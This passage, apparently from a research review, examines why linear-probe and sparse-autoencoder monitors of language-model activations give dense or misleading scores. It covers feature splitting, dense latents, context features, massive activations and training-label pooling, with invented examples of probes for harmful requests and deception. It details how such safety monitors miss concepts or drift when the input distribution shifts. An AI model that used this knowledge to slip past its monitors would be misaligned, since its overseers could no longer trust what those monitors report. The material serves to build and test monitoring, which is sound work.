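The evidence so far fits two accounts of what the model contains. The model may have a single feature for the concept, which the SAE splits into several latents because doing so lowers its training loss. Or the model may have only the narrower features, in which case the broad concept is a category that people use when they label data.

The argument from sparsity supports a single feature, since it shows that an SAE would split a general feature even if the model had one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) add further support in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* by proving that if activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, dictionaries of increasing size should recover the most common features first and then keep them. General latents that disappear through splitting should therefore return when the dictionary is large enough.

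The tests used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of around 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. In three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species), the two largest dictionary sizes recovered both general and specific concepts best, although some general latents faded at middle sizes and returned at larger ones.

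This is good evidence that latents don't simply keep splitting forever. It is weaker evidence about what the model uses, because patterns in the text could make a latent stable. Heap and colleagues found interpretable latents even in random networks.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has clusters of similar, narrow features, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one latent. In their examples, the narrower latents have different effects on the model's predictions. Two digits in a row would normally form one token, so a single-digit token in a base64 string is unlikely to be followed by another digit. The latent for digits therefore promotes digits as the next token much less than the latent for letters does.

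Firing frequencies can't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict 10% for the probe and 0.5% for each latent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* suggests testing whether split latents have distinct causal roles. One way would be to find the direction that all the latents in a group share, remove it from each of them, and check whether the model still responds to the concept. The response should disappear for every variant if the model has a single feature for the concept, but mostly remain if it has only narrower features. For example, twenty perpendicular directions of equal length each have a cosine similarity of 0.22 with their average, so removing the average direction would take away only 5% of each one's squared length.

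The experiment on "short" was close to this test. Chanin and colleagues removed a part of the latent that made up less than 2% of its squared length, and the latent's effect on the first-letter task almost vanished. This favours a single feature for "starts with S". But the experiment covered one latent in one dictionary, and spelling may be a poor guide to concepts like harmful intent. The answer could easily differ between concepts.

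### When a monitor should sum latents

A probe is usually the better starting point for a company that has labelled examples of the whole concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found no condition in which SAE probes were better on average, even with very few examples.

Summing a group of latents makes more sense when there are no labelled examples but people can recognise the relevant latents from the texts that activate them. It also helps when reviewers need to know which variant of a concept caused an alarm. For example, a cyberattack monitor could show that the phishing latent fired, whereas a probe gives only a number.

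The sum should weight each latent by how well its direction aligns with the concept. With equal weights, the "short" latent would count about five times as much as the main "starts with S" latent, although the two contribute similar amounts along the probe direction.

The company should also test the group as a whole, because the latents' errors add up. If it finds only sixteen of the twenty latents in the earlier example, the monitor misses at least 20% of the tokens where the concept is present. If each of the twenty latents wrongly fires on 0.05% of other tokens, and these errors do not overlap, the group wrongly fires on 1% of them. Absorption makes it harder to find every latent, since almost any common word beginning with S could have its own latent that fires instead of the general one.

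The group of latents takes little compute to evaluate if the SAE uses a ReLU or JumpReLU, because each latent needs only its own weighted sum. With TopK, the monitor must compute every latent in the dictionary to determine which are active. A company could avoid most of this computation by running a probe on all traffic and computing the latents only for texts that the probe flags.

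## Position, topic and other signals that persist across a passage

A model may need some information on every token, such as how far into a sentence the token is or what the passage is about. A feature carrying that information would itself be dense, and the score of any probe with a component along its direction would vary with it. The explanations so far instead start from rare features and attribute the density to how a probe or an SAE reads them.

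### The directions behind dense latents

SAEs contain some latents that fire often, even though their training favours latents that fire rarely. Sun and colleagues tested whether these dense latents are an accident of training or reflect something in the model. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and picked out the latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They then removed the subspace spanned by those latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained.

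With the dense latents' subspace removed from its input, the new SAE learned almost no dense latents. If training produced them from any input, it should have learned about as many as the first SAE. In a control that removed the subspace of an equal number of rarer latents instead, the dense latents came back. The results were the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents, which levelled off early.

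Dense latents therefore depend on particular directions in the model's activations, but the experiment doesn't settle what those directions contain. The control removed the same number of rarer latents, but these probably account for less of the variance, so removing them was a milder change. Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of sparse features, but they can't yet tell these from features that really are dense.

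Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop abstract, reports that the two latents in a pair never fire together. We would expect this if the model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative. A latent's value can't fall below zero, so the SAE needs one latent for each sign. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, built an SAE without this restriction, and one of its latents was positive on "man" and negative on "woman".

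A linear probe has no such restriction. If each latent in a pair fires on 40% of tokens, the direction they share is active on 80% of them. The score of a probe with a component along that direction rises when one latent fires and falls when the other does.

### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into classes. The table gives five of them.

| Class | What the latents follow | Where they are common |
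|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, text throughout |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Context-binding | The main idea of the current stretch of text | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | In some cases, how uncertain the model's prediction is | Last layers |
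| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Last layer |

They also found a pair aligned with the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. This pair belongs with the very large components covered in the next section.

To find position latents, researchers measured activations along each latent's direction in 5,000 texts and checked whether the values rose or fell with distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. The paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks inserted in the middle of a paragraph, so they seem to track real paragraphs and not just formatting.

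Nullspace latents have a large share of their encoder weight in directions that barely affect the model's last multiplication. In that step, the model multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token, and some directions contribute almost nothing to the product. At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents had more than a fifth of their encoder weight in the ten directions that contribute least. Three quarters of those latents were dense, and these dense ones made up 40% of all the dense latents in that SAE.

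A direction that the matrix maps to zero can still affect the prediction, because the model first rescales the activation to a standard size. Suppose the useful part of an activation has a length of 10. Adding a perpendicular part of the same length raises the total to 14.1, so after rescaling the useful part is 29% smaller than it would have been. The scores of the possible next tokens move closer together, and the prediction becomes less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed the information along one pair of nullspace latents, the model's predictions became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed, which supports this account. Other nullspace latents had little or no effect.

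The context-binding latents matter most for probes. They fire on long runs of tokens, but what they seem to detect changes from text to text. In one text, a pair of these latents at layer 12 separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference.

Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by steering. They gave the model the start of a text, pushed its activations towards one latent or the other, and let it write a continuation. Another language model then judged whether the continuation was closer to passages where the first latent had fired or passages where the second had. The judge rated about 2–5% of cases unclear when these passages came from the same text, and 53–80% when they came from other texts. These figures cover the eleven pairs that responded best to steering.

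The model may use these directions to temporarily store whatever the passage is about. However, a continuation usually resembles passages from its own text more than passages from elsewhere, so some of the increase would probably appear for any latent. The same test on ordinary sparse latents would show how much. If the model does use the directions this way, a probe that picks one up has learned something that holds only in its training texts. The direction might represent weapons in those texts and healthcare in the next document, and the probe's score would rise for both.

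A probe can also pick up token position. If the positive examples are longer than the negatives, they contain more late tokens, so the mean difference includes some of the position direction. The score would then rise gradually through any long text. Sun and colleagues did not measure how much of a probe's variation comes from dense directions, and they could explain fewer than half of the dense latents.

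### Can a dictionary do without dense latents?

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a change to the training penalty removes most dense latents. The usual penalty for a JumpReLU SAE is proportional to the average number of active latents, which equals the sum of all the firing frequencies. It makes no difference to this sum whether one latent fires on 40% of tokens or eight latents fire on 5% each. Their version adds a term for the squared frequency. If pᵢ is the firing frequency of latent i, the penalty is proportional to

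Σ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀)

where p₀ is the frequency at which the second term becomes as large as the first. With p₀ at 10%, a latent that fires on 40% of tokens costs 0.4 × 5, or 2. Eight latents that fire on 5% each cost 0.6 in total.

They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty suppressed the dense latents and left the firing frequencies of the others largely unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse at the same average number of active latents, but still compared well with TopK and gated SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) later used an aggressive version of the penalty on Google's Gemma 3 models and eliminated every latent with a firing frequency above 10%.

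This could mean that dense latents are unnecessary, or that the dictionary can encode the same signal in another way. Suppose a dense direction marks the 40% of tokens that are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. An SAE could drop its one latent for this direction and add a little of the direction to eight narrower latents, such as one for plural nouns and one for past-tense verbs. No latent would then be dense, but the reconstruction would still contain the direction on the same 40% of tokens. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility. One of them also agreed it was plausible when a commenter suggested that the penalty might be splitting up dense subspaces in this way.

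The second reading fits the evidence better. If the new SAEs had lost the dense directions, their reconstruction should have become clearly worse, assuming those directions account for as much of the activations as the nullspace results suggest. The workshop abstract reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but different latents within it, so the individual latents are partly arbitrary. A direct test would measure how accurately an SAE with the new penalty reconstructs the dense subspace of an ordinary SAE.

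Neither result shows that the model could work without the signal. Researchers have to change the model's activations to learn that, as Sun and colleagues did with the nullspace pair. Like splitting, the penalty leaves a probe's scores unchanged.

### How context raises the scores of a whole passage

A context feature is active over many tokens because attention carries it forward. If a chemistry feature is active on the words "acid" and "base", attention can carry part of it to an "and" a few words later, although "and" has nothing to do with chemistry.

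In DeepMind's study of harmful intent, Smith and colleagues found that a probe on the marker that closes the user's turn worked about as well as one that took the highest value over the whole prompt. The marker is the same in every prompt, so its score can differ between harmful and harmless prompts only because of information from earlier tokens.

Context features affect a probe's scores in the same way as the passwords and firewalls in the earlier cyberattack example, except that a context feature raises the scores across a whole passage at once.

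Suppose a company trains a probe to detect requests for help with chemical weapons. Most of its positive examples are about chemistry and many contain step-by-step instructions, but few of the negative examples have either property. In this invented example, the probe has a constant of −2 and a threshold of 0. It adds 1.5 when the topic is chemistry, 1 when the text gives instructions, and a smaller amount that depends on the token itself. The probe then scores a harmless school lesson: "Good morning. Today we neutralise an acid. Add the base slowly and stir. Then we break for lunch."

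| Token | Chemistry topic | Instructions | Token's own part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| morning | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| acid | 1.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Add | 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| the | 1.5 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| base | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| slowly | 1.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| and | 1.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| stir | 1.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| lunch | 1.5 | 0 | −0.6 | −1.1 |

The probe fires on every word of the instruction, including "the" and "and". Without the two context features, no token would score above −1.1. The score is higher on "lunch" than on "morning" because the chemistry feature is still active after the text stops discussing chemistry.

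The scores here are dense in all three senses, since they are nonzero, graded and often above the threshold. Yet only two context features and a little variation between tokens produce them, so a passage can have dense scores even when few features are active. Keyword-driven false alarms instead produce high scores on "acid" and "base" and low scores in between.

### Slow and fast parts of an activation

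*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) approximated each token's activation as closely as possible with a weighted sum of the preceding activations. With 500 preceding tokens, this sum accounted for up to 80% of the variance.

Some of the 80% would arise by chance. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 500 random directions capture about 12% of a random vector's squared length, and more when activations vary mainly in a few dimensions, as real ones do. Lubana and colleagues therefore compared real activations with artificial sequences whose statistics stay the same throughout a text, and found much more structure over time in the real ones. Part of the 80% could also come from components common to all text, which any 500 tokens would predict.

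They also found that activations vary in more independent ways further into a text. If this means that more features are active on later tokens, interference should also grow. A probe's scores would then spread out towards the end of a long document even if the concept did not change. They did not test this prediction on probes.

Lubana and colleagues then built a tool that splits each activation into a part it can predict from earlier tokens and a new part. For Gemma 2 2B, the predictable part made up roughly three quarters to four fifths of the reconstruction by size, but on its own it explained only 11–17% of the variance, while the new part explained about 65%. This could happen if the predictable part is a large vector that changes little from one token to the next. The predictable part would then set the general level of a probe's score in a passage, and the new part would produce most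 of the variation between neighbouring tokens.

Ordinary SAEs capture the slow-changing part of the activations less well than the fast-changing part. The researchers split the activations into slow and fast halves with equal energy and scored each half's similarity to the latents from 0 to 1. Three kinds of SAE scored 0.35–0.37 with the slow half and 0.54 with the fast half. The predictable part from the researchers' own tool scored 0.75 with the slow half.

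They trace this to the training penalty, which is applied to each token separately. This is mathematically equivalent to assuming that the latents on one token are unrelated to those on the next. They also prove that if activations vary locally in at least as many dimensions as an SAE has active latents, an SAE with low error must use different latents even for some activations that are close together. A signal that changes smoothly through a passage can therefore show up as a series of latents that each fire briefly. A probe takes one weighted sum of the whole activation, so it can follow the smooth signal directly and look dense next to latents that describe the same text.

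The strength of the context part varies by layer. The split worked well about halfway through the models, but at layer 26 of a Llama model, about 81% of the way through, the new part dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that isn't needed to predict the next token. If so, a probe at a late layer should give less persistent scores than a probe at a middle layer.

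### Features of a whole turn

Other researchers have designed SAEs around the difference between slow and fast signals. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a training term that encourages one part of the dictionary to take similar values on neighbouring tokens. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) train an SAE on activations averaged over each turn of a conversation. They note that latents for broad concepts often fire at scattered positions in a passage, so similarity between neighbouring tokens may be the wrong training objective.

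Averaging scores over a turn isolates the context part because token-level variation mostly cancels out. Suppose the context part of a score has a standard deviation of 1 between turns, and the token part has a standard deviation of 2 within a turn. On a single token, the context accounts for 20% of the variance. If the tokens vary independently, averaging over 400 of them reduces the token part's standard deviation to 0.1, and the context accounts for 99% of the variance in the average.

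Der and colleagues trained their SAE on the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. In one held-out conversation, the assistant states that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95 (it is 88). An ordinary SAE gave latents for digits and arithmetic, while their turn-averaged SAE gave a latent for incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind, which is a property of the whole answer rather than any one word.

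They picked that example by hand, but they also compared the SAEs on 2,000 turns. A language model read descriptions of the active latents and tried to pick the matching turn out of ten. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with an ordinary SAE, using each latent's highest value in the turn, and 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged SAE. When asked which list described the turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged one in 79.7% of cases. The ordinary latents were better for identifying a text by its details, while the turn-averaged ones were better for describing its general character. Both tests depend on automated descriptions and an automated judge, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which summarizes the work, asks readers to treat its contents as preliminary.

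The method suits linear probes particularly well. Because a probe's score is a weighted sum, its average score over a turn is exactly the score of the average activation:

average of sₜ = w·x̄ + b

where sₜ is the score on token t and x̄ is the average activation over the turn. A turn-averaged SAE breaks x̄ into latents, so a company could use it to see which properties of a turn account for a high average score. In the chemistry lesson, the list should include chemistry and instructions. An ordinary SAE is a poor substitute, because an average activation looks unlike the activation of any single token. In the Qwen experiments, an ordinary SAE's error was 0.355 on averages, compared with 0.162 on individual tokens and 0.097 for the turn-averaged SAE on averages.

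### Does a score follow the context or the token?

A quick first check is whether high scores come in runs. Sun and colleagues did this for latents by dividing the average run length by the length expected by chance. If a probe fires on 40% of tokens, independently for each token, the average run is 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 tokens. If the actual average is 20, runs are about twelve times longer than expected. Long runs don't prove that context is responsible, though, because a probe that responds only to the words themselves would also give a long run on a list of chemical names.

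A better test keeps the words the same and changes what comes before them. The sentence "Add it slowly and stir until it thickens" could follow a chemistry lesson, a custard recipe or a request for help with a weapon. If the same word scores differently in the three versions, the difference must come from the context. If the words' scores all rise or all fall by a similar amount, the probe is probably reading a context feature. Bajwa and Poesio used this design for one pair of examples in their heatmap.

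The openings should be the same length. Otherwise the sentence is at a different position in each version, and position features alone could change its score. Deleting the opening is worse, because the sentence then starts the text, and the first tokens of a text often have unusual activations.

One can measure how much the token contributes to the score by keeping the opening of a text and changing the words that follow. Combining several openings with several sentences lets one calculate how much of the variance comes from each. A second test is to switch the topic halfway through a text and count how many tokens the score takes to settle at its new level. If the score changes at once, the probe follows the tokens or a context feature that updates quickly. If the score takes 200 tokens to settle, a monitor built on the probe will keep giving raised scores to harmless text that follows something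 suspicious.

### When a monitor needs a persistent score

Some properties that companies want to detect belong to a whole passage. If a user has spent ten messages planning an attack and then writes "Yes, go on", the last message is harmful only because of the earlier ones. A probe that ignored context would miss the harm. Deception can also extend across a whole answer.

Der and colleagues describe a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refuses a user's requests, then complies, and finally produces repetitive nonsense. When they traced the nonsense back through the model with turn-averaged latents, they found a latent for attempts to override safety rules. The ordinary SAE had no latent specifically for such attempts, and tracing with it led to latents for chemical names and a data format instead.

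Persistence is unhelpful when the monitor has to find a specific place in a text, such as a password in a long file. It is also unhelpful when the persistent feature only accompanies the target, as in the chemistry lesson. In that case, the company can add ordinary chemistry lessons to the negative examples, like the harmless security text in the cyberattack example. Isolated sentences with the same chemical words would not be enough, because a single sentence may not activate the topic feature as strongly as a whole lesson does.

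Subtracting a passage's average score from each token's score also removes the effect of topic, and it needs no new training data. This works well for finding a password, but it could make a deception probe miss an answer that is deceptive throughout, because no token would score far above the answer's average.

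## Very large components shared by all tokens

Some components of an activation hardly depend on the text but can be much larger than those that do. A probe direction that overlaps them even slightly gives scores far from zero for reasons unrelated to the probe's concept.

The average activation is one such part, since it is generally not zero. Another comes from massive activations, a few entries that can be 100,000 times larger than others (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*). In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two fixed entries of the vector, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that they also typically occur on words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". The values barely change with the input or across most middle layers. Later layers direct much of their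 attention to the tokens with massive activations, which in effect adds a nearly constant vector at every position.

### How a shared component moves a score

We can write a token's activation as

x = m + s v + content

where m is the average activation and v is a vector of length 1 along the first principal component, or dominant direction. The number s is the token's distance from the average along v. The probe's score is then

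score = (w·m + b) + s(w·v) + w·content

The part in brackets is the same for every token. The middle term depends on s, and most of the information about the text is in the last term.

Suppose a probe for French words overlaps v by 0.02, little more than a random direction would in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Suppose also that one token in a hundred has a component of 3,000 along v, and the others have none. The average component is then 30, so s is 2,970 on the tokens with the large component and −30 on the rest.

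| Token | w·m + b | s | s(w·v) | w·content | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start-of-text marker | −2 | 2,970 | 59.4 | 0.1 | 57.5 |
| waiter | −2 | −30 | −0.6 | 1.2 | −1.4 |
| said | −2 | −30 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −2.9 |
| bonjour | −2 | −30 | −0.6 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| first full stop | −2 | 2,970 | 59.4 | −0.2 | 57.2 |

The marker and the full stop score more than twenty times as high as "bonjour". The ordinary words keep their order and spacing, because s is the same for all of them. A monitor that takes the maximum over all tokens would flag every text. If it takes the mean instead, a single massive token adds 3 to the score of a 20-token text but only 0.3 for a 200-token text, so short texts would score higher.

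Training a probe on every token can prevent this, because massive tokens then appear among both the positives and the negatives. A score of 57 on a negative example adds a large loss, so logistic regression should learn weights nearly orthogonal to v. The Fisher discriminant also gives v little weight, because it divides by the variance, which is large along v. But if a probe is trained only on the last token of each text, its training data may contain no massive tokens. This may be one reason Sadeghi and Becker's last-token probes did worse when applied to every token.

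### When the constant stops working

Training sets the constant b to offset the average activation's contribution to the score, w·m. Suppose w·m is 10 and b is −12. If the average activation on new text points the same way but is 20% longer, every score rises by 2, and a token's probability that would have been 0.12 becomes 0.50. The AUROC would stay the same, but the false positive rate could rise sharply. The constant corrects for the dominant component in the same way, so the correction works only while s has the same distribution as in training.

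Many researchers standardise activations before training a probe, by subtracting each entry's training average and dividing by its standard deviation. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out that this cannot change whether a linear probe with a constant can separate two classes. Standardising does matter when training penalises large weights, because an entry with large values needs only a small weight to move the score, so the penalty barely limits its influence. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) standardises for a similar reason, then reuses the saved training averages and deviations on other datasets. A probe built this way is equivalent to an ordinary linear probe with different weights and a different constant, so its scores still shift if the average activation changes.

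SAE latents provide direct evidence about the average activation, because their pre-activations split into the same two parts, a constant w·m and a part that varies with the token. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) gives the example of an activation entry that is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A weight of 0.01 on that entry adds 10 to every pre-activation, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10. Before training, a latent with the first weight therefore fires on every token, and a latent with the second fires on none.

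They measure the problem with γ, the length of the average activation divided by the overall size of the variation around it. Along a random direction, the constant part of the activation is typically about γ times as large as the variation between tokens. By their formula, about one random latent in 100,000 never fires on a sample of 100,000 tokens if γ is 1, but about a third never fire if γ is 10. By symmetry, the same fraction fires on every token.

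In AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, subtracting the average activation cut the share of latents that were dead before training from 98% to under 5%. The subtraction changed little in GPT-2, where γ is below 1, or in Pythia, so the average activation alone is unlikely to shift scores very far in those language models. However, Simon and colleagues rescaled each token's activation before calculating γ, which shrinks the activations of massive tokens. Their untrained latents also lacked the fitted constant that a trained probe usually has.

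### Where the dominant direction gets its variance

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component in the middle layers of ten language models accounted for from 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 9B to 99.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

A few extreme tokens can account for nearly all of the variance, because variance depends on squared distances. They can therefore make activations look almost one-dimensional in these figures. In the invented example, if the content has an overall standard deviation of 50, the 1% of tokens that are massive put 97% of the variance along v. Delisle and Tan counted tokens with very long activation vectors in three real models and found that they made up only 1.4% to 2.9% of the total.

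In some models, nearly all of the effect comes from the first token. The table shows the first principal component's share of the variance, recalculated without that token.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In Gemma 2 2B, leaving out all special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, reduced the share from 77% to 15%.

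The choice of tokens may also explain why *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum values of about 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 for Llama-3-8B. A measurement that omitted Llama's start marker would miss most of the effect.

The massive component can also move to tokens other than the first. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without its usual start marker, the share excluding the first token rose from 3% to 91%. If a probe is trained on texts with the marker and then run on excerpts without it, massive components may appear on tokens where they were absent in training. The first principal component's share also varies by layer. In Pythia 1.4B, it was 93% in a middle layer but 11% in the last.

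In Pythia 1.4B, the average and the dominant direction had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.95, as one would expect if the massive tokens pull the average towards themselves.

This direction also inflates a common measure of SAE quality, the share of variance explained. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models, that unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. A breakdown of a probe's score into latents may therefore be seriously incomplete even if the SAE explains nearly all of the total variance.

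The part of the activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct may still be sparse. The dictionaries were fairly small, and in GPT-2, allowing 128 active latents instead of 64 reduced the unexplained share from 15% to 11%. On tokens with very large activation norms, the SAEs used about 63 of their 64 active latents to reconstruct the dominant direction, which left almost none for the content.

### Probe accuracy without the dominant direction

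In an appendix, Delisle and Tan trained probes on four text classification tasks: two on sentiment, one on news topics and one on emotions. The probes used the average activation over up to the first 64 tokens of each text. The table gives the probes' average accuracy on the full activation, the activation without the dominant direction, and that direction alone.

| Model | Full activation | Direction removed | Direction alone |
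|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 38.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 83.9% | 83.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% | 86.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.2% | 86.3% | 38.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.4% | 86.6% | 39.8% |

Guessing would score about 35% if the classes were equally common. The direction with most of the variance is therefore almost useless for these tasks, and removing it does not reduce accuracy.

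But a separate probe was trained for each condition, so the results show only that a probe can work without the dominant direction. A probe trained on the full activation may still use it. The results are also for whole texts, so they don't show how much the direction contributes to token scores.

### Long activation vectors

The length of an activation affects its score even without a massive component, because

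w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(w, x)

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. If two activations point the same way but one is twice as long, its w·x is also twice as large. The model barely sees this difference, because it rescales the activation before each attention block and multi-layer perceptron reads it. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much.

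They then trained SAEs on Qwen3-8B with a different pre-activation:

‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, wᵢ) + constant

Setting a = 1 gives an ordinary SAE, and setting a = 0 removes the effect of length. The value of a was learned during training. When all latents shared one value, it ended at about 0.26. When each latent had its own, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

Of the 64,450 latents that ever fired in the ordinary SAE, 55,789 had no counterpart in the new one. Across these 55,789 latents, 86% of firings were on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations. On eight classification tasks, the average accuracy of the best single latent rose from 67% to 81% with the new SAE.

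This does not show that all 55,789 latents merely detect length. Even two SAEs of the same kind shared only about half to two thirds of their latents in Delisle and Tan's experiments. A language model judged about one in five latents interpretable in each of Naihin and Stambler's SAEs. The ordinary SAE was also better at sentiment, and the new method lost its advantage in the deep layers of some older models.

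The most direct evidence about probes comes from Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models, using raw activations, activations rescaled to length 1, or the length alone. Probes on the rescaled activations were almost as accurate as probes on the raw ones, while probes on length alone were close to chance.

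Length therefore adds variation to probe scores without adding much information, at least for these concepts. The study measured accuracy rather than the spread of token scores, so the amount of variation is unknown. It is probably larger in Gemma, because Aparin and Gaintseva found that lengths varied much more there than in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen.

### Testing a probe for shared components

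Shared components can explain why scores are far from zero and why a few tokens have extreme scores. They can also make a probe fire on most tokens if its constant no longer offsets them. They are a much weaker explanation for graded scores on ordinary words, because massive components affect only a few percent of tokens and a fixed average shifts every score equally. This conclusion about probes is inferred from work on activations, latents and accuracy, but it is easy to check with a trained probe.

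One can test whether the average activation has shifted between the training text and new text by centring with the new text's average instead of the training average, then counting how often the probe fires. This moves every score by the same amount, so it can change the firing frequency but not the spread of the scores. A few tokens with massive activations can distort the average, so the geometric median, which Simon and colleagues prefer for SAEs, is a safer choice.

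To remove the dominant direction, one can replace w with

w − (w·v)v

This has the same effect on the scores as removing the direction from every activation, apart from a constant, and it adds no computation when the monitor runs. If the standard deviation of the scores on ordinary tokens barely changes, the dominant direction was not making those scores graded. Scoring the first token and the punctuation separately shows whether the extreme scores come from those tokens.

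Normalising each activation to length 1 tests the effect of length, but the probe then needs retraining and a new threshold. It is better to remove the dominant direction v before normalising. Otherwise, if a token has a component of 3,000 along v and content of length 50, the content has a length of less than 0.02 after normalising.

The cosine similarity probe that Tyagi and Heimersheim tested also ignores the activation's length. It compares the activation's angle to the average positive example with its angle to the average negative one. Without centring, a large shared component would bring both cosines close to 1 and leave only a small difference between them.

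These changes should apply only to the copy of the activation that the probe reads, because the model itself depends on the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan deleted that direction from Qwen's activations as the model ran, the loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4.

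## Labels, pooling and dataset artifacts

A probe's token scores also depend on how researchers labelled its training data. They usually label whole texts, because marking the harmful words in thousands of conversations would be slow and often arbitrary. However, heatmaps and live monitors use the probe's score on every token.

The simplest way to get token labels from text labels is to copy each text's label onto all of its tokens. Suppose half of the training texts are harmful, and 5% of the tokens in each harmful text are themselves harmful. The other 95% are ordinary words that look the same in both kinds of text. About 49% of all ordinary tokens (0.95/1.95) then come from harmful texts. Logistic regression fits that share, which corresponds to a score of −0.05, just below the usual threshold of zero. The score correctly estimates the chance that the token comes from a text labelled harmful,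 but most people read it as the chance that the token itself is harmful. Because ordinary tokens score so close to the threshold, a little interference is enough to make the probe fire on many of them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), makes the same argument about conversations. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, standard training pushes the predicted probability of harm towards 0.5 throughout the opening.

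### How pooling divides the training signal

Researchers can instead pool the token scores into one score for the text and compare only that score with the label. Let sₜ be the score of token t, S the pooled score, p the probability that corresponds to S, and y the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). Each training step then pushes the score of token t up or down in proportion to

(y − p) × ∂S/∂sₜ

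The first factor is the same for every token in the text. It is positive for harmful texts and negative for harmless ones. The second factor depends on the pooling rule:

- With the mean of T tokens, it is 1/T for every token.
- With the maximum, it is 1 for the highest-scoring token and 0 for the rest.
- With the last token, it is 1 for that token and 0 for the rest.
- With softmax weighting, S is the sum of qₜsₜ, where the weight qₜ is e^(sₜ) divided by the sum of this quantity over all tokens. The factor is qₜ(1 + sₜ − S), because raising a token's score raises S directly and also shifts weight towards that token.

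The table gives this factor for an invented harmful prompt, "Please write malware today".

| Token | Score | Mean | Maximum | Last token | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.07 |
| write | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.07 |
| malware | 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1.16 |
| today | −2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | −0.02 |

Mean pooling pushes the scores of "Please" and "malware" up equally. Softmax weighting pushes up mainly the score of "malware" and pushes the other tokens' scores down slightly, because they are more than 1 below the pooled score of 2.6. The softmax probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested also has a temperature, which makes it behave more like the mean when high and more like the maximum when low.

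Training cannot change token scores one at a time, because all tokens share the same weights, w. Raising one token's score requires adding a multiple of its activation to w, which also raises the score of any token with a similar activation. Under mean pooling, training therefore moves w along the text's average activation, which favours features that stay active across many tokens.

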